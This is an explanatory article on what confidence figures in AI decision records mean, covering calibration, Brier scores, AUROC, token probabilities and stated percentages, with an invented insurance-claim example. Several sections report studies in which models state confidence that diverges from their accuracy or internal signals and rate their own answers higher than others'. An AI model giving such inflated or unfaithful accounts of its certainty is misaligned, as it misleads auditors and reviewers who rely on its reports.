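# What confidence a language-model system can honestly report in a decision record

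## What is a confidence figure, and what would make it honest?

A confidence figure is a number, stored with an AI system's decision, that readers take as the chance that the decision was right. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Companies use the systems to answer mortgage questions, draft clinical notes and recommend what to do with insurance claims. The software around the model often logs each decision, and the log entry may include a line such as "confidence: 0.90".

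Meteorologists have compared their percentages with the weather for more than seventy years, so the 90% in a rain forecast has a track record. A percentage in a log looks similar, but it has no track record unless somebody compiles one.

### The decision record and its readers

A *decision record* is the full log entry for one decision, including its input, output, reasons, software versions and any confidence figure. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has the system produce one "evidence record" per decision, which lists the policy clauses behind the decision and carries a cryptographic seal that reveals later tampering. For scientific computing, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends also recording the exact input, the model's settings, its confidence estimate and the rule that turned its output into an action.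 The aim is to let authorised people reconstruct the decision afterwards, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls auditability.

People who read a decision record tend to do so long after the decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage product to a customer. Months later the underwriters find the product unsuitable, a loan officer escalates the complaint, and the risk and compliance teams have to work out which version of the assistant was running at the time. They also describe a hospital whose patient safety office notices late follow-up on abnormal test results from visits where an assistant had drafted the notes. Regulators may read the same files. None of these readers saw the decision being made, so the stored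 number may be their only evidence of how sure the system was.

*Brain API* (2026) poses six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision, including why the system rejected each alternative and whether the auditor can re-derive the decision. The design's detailed record was enough to answer all six, while an ordinary log of admitted and refused requests was enough to answer two. The gap is unsurprising because the designers chose the questions themselves. A more important limitation is that re-deriving a decision only confirms that the system picked the top-ranked option that passed its policies. It doesn't show whether the ranking was any good, which is what a confidence figure is supposed to indicate.

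A reader can also mistake a number for a probability. The sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) concerns a faulty air-handling unit with two candidate diagnoses, a bad sensor and a broken damper linkage. Before human review, the sensor diagnosis has a "raw margin" of 0.907 and the linkage diagnosis has one of 0.839. The reviewer rejects one argument because it does not cover that unit's serial number, and adds another, that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's margin falls to −1.016, and the reviewer approves the linkage diagnosis. Since a probability cannot be negative, a reader who saw 0.907 before the review and took it to mean "91% likely" would have misread the output of a rule for scoring arguments.

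### The event behind the number

Even when a confidence figure is a real probability, the record has to name the event it refers to. Suppose, in an invented case, that an insurer's system reads the file for claim 4127, decides "not covered", and states 90% confidence. That figure could be the probability that the policy, properly read, excludes the loss, that the claimant never gets the refusal overturned, or that a senior claims handler with the same file would decide the same way. A wrong refusal stands whenever the claimant gives up, and two handlers can misread a clause in the same way, so 90% might be about right for one of these events and far too high for another.

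Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that every standard check on confidence needs two inputs per case, a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output was correct. For multiple-choice questions or computer code with tests, the task itself supplies the judgment. For free-form text, where many answers may be acceptable, nobody has settled how to define either input. Even short answers need some interpretation. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, had to use a second language model to decide whether "the FBI" matches "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

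When a system acts in several steps, a confidence figure is also ambiguous because it could refer to the success of one step or of the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying accurate figures for each step can still give the wrong figure for the task.

The observations used to check a forecast may also contain errors. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a public guide to checking forecasts, admits that forecasters mostly ignore these errors, which is acceptable when they are much smaller than the forecast's own. A rain gauge's errors are usually that small, but an insurance auditor's may not be. For claim 4127, "right" means that the insurer's auditors later review the complete file and agree that the policy does not cover the loss. Their agreement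 is a proxy for the correct reading of the policy, but somebody can check and count it.

### Four places the number can come from

Figures in decision records come mainly from four sources.

- A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text, for instance to the word "not" in "not covered", given all the text before it.
- A *stated confidence* is a level that the model writes out when asked, such as "90%".
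- An *agreement rate* is the share of repeated answers, from one model or several, that reach the same conclusion.
- A *conformal set* is a set of possible answers, built from past cases so that it contains the right one at a chosen long-run rate.

A model can have accurate token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense insist that evaluators state which signal they tested. A log should also state which signal it records, because "Confidence: 0.90" alone could be any of several quantities, each of which can be wrong in a different way. The figure on claim 4127 is a stated confidence.

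### Two meanings of an honest figure

In 1993 the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished several ways a forecast can be good, and the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research still bases its guide on his scheme. *Quality* is how closely the forecast matches what happened, and *consistency* is how closely it matches the forecaster's own best judgment. A forecaster who privately thinks the chance of rain is 60% but announces 90% lacks consistency, even if it rains.

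A language model's confidence figure, like a human forecaster's, can be honest in two senses. It can match how often such decisions are right, which is calibration, or it can match whatever the model internally represents about its chances of being right, which researchers usually call faithfulness. It is nearly impossible for outsiders to test faithfulness in human forecasters. Brooks and Doswell (1996) did not assess whether weather forecasts matched the forecasters' judgments (consistency) because they had no access to those judgments. Researchers who have a language model's files can examine its internals, but interpreting what they find is harder, so calibration is the better place to start.

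### Calibration and how to measure it

Write $c$ for the recorded figure and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The figures are calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the system records. Of decisions marked 80%, 80% turn out right.

Suppose the invented insurer has audited 400 earlier decisions in which the system reported 90% confidence, and found 300 of them right. The system was right 75% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 79%, so chance does not explain the gap from the reported 90%.

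Calibration is a property of a group of decisions, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. Even if the auditors later uphold the decision on claim 4127, the 90% was too high for decisions of its kind, assuming the claim resembles the 400.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts gaps of this sort into one number. The analyst sorts $N$ decisions into $M$ groups, or bins, by recorded figure and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size $n_m$:

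$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For the insurer's single group, the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. When there are many different confidence figures, the ECE depends on how many bins the analyst uses and where their borders fall, so it is hard to compare with other ECEs unless the binning is reported. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

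The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between figure and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried about forecasters who game the scoring system by announcing something other than what they expect, and he wanted a score that would give them no reason to.

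The algebra for why this one works is short. Suppose decisions of some kind are right with true probability $q$, and the record shows $r$. The expected score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the recorded figure $r$, and the penalty $(r-q)^2$ is zero only when $r = q$. For the 400 audited decisions, recording 0.90 gives 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21, and recording 0.75 gives 0.1875, the lowest total that any single figure can give.

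Compare a score that looks just as reasonable, the plain distance between figure and outcome. At 75% accuracy, recording 0.75 costs 0.375 on average, 0.90 costs 0.30, and 1.00 costs only 0.25. Anyone who wanted a good result under that rule would write "100%" every time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected reward for announcing $P$ when the forecaster's real judgment is $Q$. The rule is *strictly proper* if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ always holds, with equality only when $P = Q$. (They count rewards, so higher is better; the Brier score with its sign reversed qualifies.)

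The incentive works only on somebody who is trying to score well. An auditor can compute a Brier score over last year's log to learn how good the figures were, but that won't make the model's next figure more accurate unless developers train the model on the score or somebody corrects the figures.

### Calibrated and useless

Perfectly calibrated confidence figures can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can do the same by always reporting the long-run average for the date, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as "calibrated by construction". For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons, warns against relying on expected calibration error (ECE) alone.

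What the constant figure lacks is *discrimination*, the ability to separate right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right decision $i$ and one wrong decision $j$ at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher figure, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

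An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so a system could halve every figure it records and score the same.

A separate invented batch of 200 decisions shows the difference. 100 are routine, with 95 right, and 100 depend on disputed policy wording, with 55 right. Overall accuracy is again 75%. Here are four ways to fill in the confidence field, with each distinct figure as its own bin for the ECE.

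| Figure recorded | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 on every decision | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on every decision | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if routine, 0.80 if disputed | 0.145 | 0.180 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 if routine, 0.55 if disputed | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.77 |

Reporting 0.75 for every file gives a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help a reviewer with time to recheck fifty files choose which ones. The 0.99 and 0.80 figures are badly overconfident, but they direct the reviewer to the files more likely to be wrong, and they even beat the constant 0.75 on the Brier score. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score into a calibration penalty, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder that depends only on overall accuracy. In the last row, the penalty is 0 and the credit is 0.04, which accounts for the entire drop from 0.1875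 to 0.1475.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, but that depends on the reader. Someone deciding which files to reopen needs confidence figures that rank decisions by how likely they are to be correct, which is what AUROC measures. A good AUROC doesn't help someone reading a single record decide how far to trust its decision. That reader needs the figure to be calibrated, so that decisions reported at 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

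Organisations that want any of these measurements will probably have to make their own. The same two authors looked through public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Faithfulness to what the model represents

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read information from them. Sarfati and colleagues did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events that also states a probability for each answer. The stated probabilities were too high in the upper range. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. A probe trained to predict from the activations whether a forecast would be correct had a lower expected calibration error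 (ECE), 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

The probe and the stated figure had nearly identical AUROCs, about 0.76, so the probe was no better at picking out the wrong forecasts. That counts against the idea that the model contained the right probability internally but output a different one, at least for this model. The probe's advantage was in scale, and the researchers had fitted it to known outcomes, which tends to get the scale right. An analyst might have closed much of the gap by correcting the stated figures against past results, without looking inside the model.

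The same team's results on GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence of unreported information. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the stated figure, and it still did better after the team removed cases where the reasoning text had already revealed the probability.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that tracks how often the model gets a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction tracks the confidence it states. The two are almost perpendicular (the cosine between them stays below 0.04 at every layer), but they should roughly line up if the stated figure were a readout of the accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in Llama and Mistral models of similar size. In these small models, then, the stated figure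 does not look like a direct reading of the accuracy signal.

A confidence figure can also be calibrated without being faithful to the model at all. Suppose the insurer replaces the 0.90 on claim 4127 with 0.75, based on the 400 audits. The new figure is calibrated for that group, but it comes from the insurer's audit history and no longer reports anything in the model. It is still honest if the record labels it that way. *MetaFaith* (2025) found a related conflict in experiments on four models. Two methods designed to bring confidence closer to correctness, Fact-and-Reflection and Shifting Attention to Relevance, sharply reduced the match between the models' wording and their internal confidence.

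For the opposite case, a figure may report the internal state accurately when the internal state is itself wrong. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step $s$ of a model's written reasoning by

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|,$$

where $D$ is how decisive the wording sounds and $C$ is an estimate of internal confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 6% of the answers right. Its wording averaged 0.68 for decisiveness, and three different estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. On average, words and internals roughly agreed, and both sat far above the accuracy. The comparison is loose, because confidence in a reasoning step is not the probability that the final answer is right. Still, across five datasets the model's accuracy ranged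 from 6% to 76% while its overall faithfulness score, by the estimate based on internal activations, stayed between 0.76 and 0.79. A reader could learn next to nothing about accuracy from that score.

The faithfulness test is also difficult to apply because we must decide what the figure should be faithful to. Gani and colleagues compared decisiveness with internal confidence over whole reasoning traces. On the same traces, the rank correlation was 0.63 when they estimated confidence from token probabilities and 0.10 when they estimated it from repeated sampling. Keeling and Street (2024) raise the philosophical version of the problem in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if such states exist, current experimental techniques may fail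 to track them.

Faithfulness is therefore the harder of the two tests to apply. It requires access to the model's internals or a stand-in for them, a choice among estimators that disagree, and the assumption that the model has a definite internal confidence for the reported figure to match. An insurer that rents its model over the internet usually cannot see the activations, but it can tell from its 400 audited files that 90% was the wrong number to store.

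## What do token probabilities say about a decision?

A language model computes token probabilities whenever it writes text, so storing one in a log takes almost no extra work. The stored number is the probability that a particular piece of text comes next. Whether it is also informative about the decision depends on how the software extracts it and on what the model wrote beforehand.

### From scores to probabilities

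Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. The software picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. Every token probability is therefore conditional on all the text before it, including what the model has already written.

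Token probabilities depend only on the differences between the tokens' scores and on a setting called the *temperature*, $T$. If a model is choosing between two tokens and one scores 3.5 higher, that token gets a probability of 0.97 at $T = 1$ and 0.85 at $T = 2$. Providers that return these probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, or "logprobs", so 0.97 appears as about −0.03.

### Reducing an answer to one figure

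The simplest case is a decision that fits in one token. An insurer could have its system answer "A" for "covered" or "B" for "not covered" and log the probability of the letter. Some of the probability usually goes to other tokens, such as "The", so analysts often rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, do this by dividing each option's probability by the total for all the allowed options. If B has 0.60, A has 0.15 and other tokens share the remaining 0.25, B's rescaled probability is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. The record should mark this figure as rescaled, because 0.80 no longer shows that a quarter of the probability went to neither answer.

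A written answer has many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and a longer answer would get less simply for being longer. *Length normalization* removes this effect by taking the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$\bar{p} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\Bigr)$$

The geometric mean of the twenty token probabilities is 0.95. If one of them drops to 0.05, the geometric mean falls to 0.82, while the ordinary average is still about 0.91. In tests on mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that the geometric mean often did better than the ordinary average, which suggests that an occasional improbable token is useful evidence of a wrong answer. But a geometric mean is not the probability of any event, so only a comparison with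 outcomes can show whether answers that score 0.82 are right about 82% of the time.

The software can also show the model the original question and the model's own answer, ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of "(A)". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this figure P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It comes closer to what a reader of the record wants, because the token now stands for a judgment of whether the answer is correct, but that judgment comes from the same model that produced the answer.

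### Exam questions and self-checks in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, including logic questions they found difficult. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

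Training probably explains much of this. Training to predict text penalizes a model by $-\log p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the frequencies. The answer letter that follows an exam question in ordinary text is usually correct, so probabilities that predict the letter well are also roughly calibrated about which answer is correct.

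The result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse. The largest model tested chose that option too rarely, even after twenty examples. Comparing a few concrete options is easier than judging whether any of them is right. An insurance form that offers only "covered" and "not covered" can have the same problem. If a page of the policy is missing and the right response is to ask for it, the two rescaled probabilities still add up to 1.

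Self-evaluation was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, especially for short answers.

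These results are four years old and mostly concern models without post-training, though they are often cited as evidence that models' confidence matches their accuracy. The only model tested after RLHF looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers corrected its temperature. Current systems also answer differently from the models tested, which widens the gap between a token probability and the chance of being right.

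### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model answers in free text and gives 0.40 probability to "not covered", 0.30 to "excluded", 0.20 to "the policy does not pay for this" and 0.10 to answers that accept the claim. A log that stores the probability of the chosen wording shows 0.40, although refusals total 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues expected poor calibration for this reason whenever a model could not see the options before answering, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer. Length normalization does not help, because it corrects for the number of tokens, not the number of ways to say the same thing.

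Labeling each possible outcome with a letter solves the problem for decisions with a short list of outcomes. For free text, researchers can sample several answers and group them by meaning. The resulting figure is a kind of agreement rate among the samples.

### Likely text and true text

A false answer can be very likely text. If most policies of a certain type exclude a loss, "not covered" is a likely continuation even for the rare policy with an added clause that restores cover. A model that fails to account for the clause may give the wrong answer a high probability, and the softmax calculation does not compare the answer with the policy.

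In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested how well token probabilities reveal fabricated answers from more recent models. They sampled at least ten answers per question and combined their token probabilities into one uncertainty score. With GPT-5.4, the score's AUROC for detecting fabricated answers ranged from 0.56, barely better than chance, on synthetic financial texts full of easily confused names to a more informative 0.81 on reading handwritten cheques.

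Repeated sampling gives no warning when every sampled answer has the same wrong meaning, so these cases are the most worrying. When certainty was calculated from token probabilities, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored as more certain than the median right answer. With an uninformative score, the figure would be about 50%. On the better datasets, token probabilities therefore helped identify many errors that sampling missed, but on the worst one they were no help. The score also used many answers, so a log that stores one token's probability from one answer contains less information.

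### When the model reasons first

Leading models now usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The log then holds the probability of the answer $a$ given both the question $x$ and one particular chain of reasoning $r$. The model's overall probability of giving that answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

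In an invented example, 70% of the possible chains for a file lead to "not covered" and 30% to "covered", each with an answer-token probability of 0.97. The overall probability of "not covered" is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.69. Yet every run logs 0.97, including those that reach "covered".

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on answering common-sense questions and sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. Each model reasoned through and answered every question 64 times. Depending on the model and task, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.85% of the runs, whether the answer was right or wrong. The models' accuracy was only 67% to 82%. Because nearly all the probabilities were close to 1, the expected calibration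 error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.30, almost as large as the error rate.

To find out why, the team took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the answer token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, and that its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to that answer. The swap is good evidence for this, since the replacement reasoning was about a different question. However, all three models are small. The team also reported calibration but not discrimination, so a difference between 0.991 and 0.9999 might still help to rank decisions.

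A confidence figure can legitimately take the model's reasoning into account. *CALIBER* points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is correct, and that careful work should change the estimate. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to make the earlier estimate, using the share of correct answers among thirty samples as its target. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task that wasn't in its training data. The probability of the answer token, however, takes the reasoning as given. If the model misreads a date early on, the answer token can still have a high probability because it is consistent with the misreading.

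In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues intended to score token probabilities against the correct answers, but recognised that a sentence such as "therefore the answer should be C" distorts the probability of the letter that follows. They still compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The token probabilities had a similar, though often slightly worse, ECE and tended to be higher than the stated confidence.

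The token probabilities of the reasoning may be more useful than those of the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* compared figures computed from the whole written solution with figures from the answer alone. The whole solution gave a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, although the confidence intervals sometimes overlapped. Right and wrong solutions differed only slightly at each token, but the differences added up over the length of the reasoning. An organisation can use this method only if it can see the token probabilities of the reasoning.

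### The 0.97 on claim 4127

Suppose the log for claim 4127 stores a token probability alongside the stated confidence of 90%. The model wrote one chain of reasoning about the policy and then answered "B" ("not covered") with a probability of 0.97.

The insurer can say that, given this file, this prompt and this reasoning, the model assigned a probability of 0.97 to B ("not covered") as the next token. If the software kept the reasoning and resampled only the letter 100 times at the same temperature, it would get B about 97 times. This is some evidence that the answer follows from the written reasoning. A probability of 0.55 would have given a reviewer reason to check whether the reasoning reached a clear conclusion.

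The insurer cannot say that its auditors have a 97% chance of agreeing with the refusal. It also cannot say that a fresh run would refuse the claim 97% of the time, because a fresh run would produce new reasoning. If the model stated its 90% figure after the same reasoning, the 0.97 doesn't corroborate it, since one misread exclusion could raise both numbers.

Only an audit like the one of the 90% figures could show how often decisions with an answer-token probability near 0.97 are right.

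### Which providers return token probabilities

Researchers disagree about how easy token probabilities are to get. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) treats them as unavailable in deployed systems, while Yaldiz and colleagues describe them as mostly accessible, even for models that customers use over the internet. For the leading commercial models, the providers' documentation now better supports the first view.

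OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide that covers models up to GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for calling Claude models with OpenAI's software, in which the log-probability field is always empty. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, Grok 4.20 and newer models don't support log probabilities.

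Google added log probabilities to Gemini models and later removed them from the Gemini 3 series. Dong (2025) announced the feature in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to see why a model on Google's cloud platform chose one word over another. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the Gemini 3 series intentionally no longer returns log probabilities. An insurer that used them to fill its confidence field would have lost them without changing anything in its own system.

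Access can also be partial. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely tokens at each position, but GPT-5.4 returned only one, which rules out rescaling probabilities over a list of answer letters. Some interfaces give no warning when log probabilities are missing. xAI's and Anthropic's documentation says that their interfaces silently ignore requests for them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that some requests to GPT-5.1 succeeded but returned no log probabilities. If logging software fills the empty field with a default value, the record will contain a confidence figure that did not come from the model.

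Organisations that run an open-weight model on their own machines can read every score, including those for the reasoning. The 0.97 on claim 4127 could come from such a model, or from a hosted model that has its built-in reasoning switched off and writes its reasoning in the visible answer, but not from GPT-6 Astra.

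## What does a model's stated percentage measure?

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The model writes "90%" one token at a time, as it writes everything else. Asking works even with hosted models whose providers withhold token probabilities, which helps explain why stated confidence is so common. But nothing about this method ensures that the percentage matches how often the model is right or what the model computes internally.

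### Ways of asking

Most prompts for confidence call for a number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had models write a best guess and then the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model answered first, and a separate prompt then requested a whole number from 0 to 100.

Other prompts offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. "Highly likely", for example, stood for 0.8 to 0.9. The crudest scale has two values. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to short factual answers. The version of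 ChatGPT they tested got 42% of the questions right but marked only 21% of its answers as uncertain.

A model's stated percentage refers to different things depending on whether an insurer asks for it before or after the model decides a claim. Asking before gets an estimate of how hard the file is, while asking after the model has refused the claim gets a judgment of that refusal. The log would show "confidence: 0.90" in both cases.

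A model can also rate an answer that it did not write. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Favourite numbers

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected stated confidence from six models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of the confidence figures it gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those.

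The two Llama 4 models in the same study wrote 90 more often than any other number, in 36% and 39% of their answers. If the insurer's system does something similar, the 90% on claim 4127 may be little more than its default for files with nothing obviously wrong. The insurer can check this without audits by counting how often 90 appears in the log. If nearly every decision has the same figure, a reviewer may learn more from a rare 60 than from another 90. The figures in Dai and Wang's study did carry some such information, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

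Models' stated figures still cluster when the scale changes. When Dai and Wang told models to answer between 60 and 100, the figures stayed bunched near the top of the new range. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the figures were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave a figure clearly outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 takes almost no effort, and it worked slightly better for all seven models that Dai and Wang tried it on. They used a measure from psychology that compares the information about correctness in the confidence figures with the information available, where 1 means that the figures capture all of it. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

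### Changes of wording

Strong models' stated scores are fairly stable when only a few words of the request change. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 queries, using two equivalent requests, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Scores can correlate highly even if one wording raises or lowers them all, which would change their calibration. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that asking for verbal expressions disturbed stated confidence more than changing the scale or a few words did, and that models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than the others.

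Instructions about attitude can change the figure much more. Miao and Ungar needed a wide range of stated confidence for their experiments, so they wrote ten notes to add to the prompt. The most pessimistic note told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to stay below 20 on most problems. A company's standing instructions to be cautious, or to sound sure, could unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. The insurer's audit result of 75% therefore applies only to the prompt that produced the 400 figures, and the insurer would need to repeat the audit if it changed the prompt.

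The spelling of an answer affects the percentage a model states. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the conversation and had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the reference spelling 11 percentage points more confidence than another correct spelling. They gave a right answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 46% of these pairs they gave both answers the same figure.

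On questions a model had originally got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer about 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the right one. The models were not told who had written the answers, and may favour answers that fit what they would have written. An insurer that uses one model to rate another model's refusals therefore needs to audit those ratings separately, because results for self-ratings won't carry over.

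### Numbers compared with phrases

People usually express doubt in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short logic stories to test whether models also do better with words. In one story, a pencil is in one of three boxes. The reader can tell where it is if the story rules out two boxes, but the question is undecidable if the story rules out only one. They gave 450 such stories, 300 of them undecidable, to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

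When Qwen3-4B completed a sentence about the object's location, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the undecidable cases. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the model still gave a definite answer in 27% of them. When the prompt asked for a number from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), the model gave a 5 in 80% of these cases.

The gap is large, but the three tests differ in more than format. The 14% excludes 61 stories in which the model listed the possibilities or repeated the premises. The numeric prompt asked the model how confident it was about the answer to a yes/no question without first asking for that answer. A 5 could therefore have meant that the model was certain the story did not settle the question, which would be correct. The result also comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model, so it does not show that numbers are worse in general.

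The team then searched the model for features (patterns of activity) that were stronger in undecidable stories and pushed the output towards words such as "might". Tripling the strength of twenty of these features corrected nearly all of the wrongly certain sentences and changed 30 of 82 wrong definite answers to "I don't know", but it lowered only 1 of 241 wrong fives. The model had given the number 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so the features that controlled its wording barely affected the number.

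Phrases have a different weakness because their meaning varies with the subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined the confidence of a phrase such as "fairly certain" as the share of answers containing it that were right. They measured this for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets. When they applied the measured values to new questions from the same dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.08, compared with 0.17 for numbers that the models stated directly. On questions from other datasets, the error for phrases rose to 0.18. The phrases' confidence rankings also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, so answers containing "fairly certain" could be right more often than those containing "likely" on one subject and less often on another.

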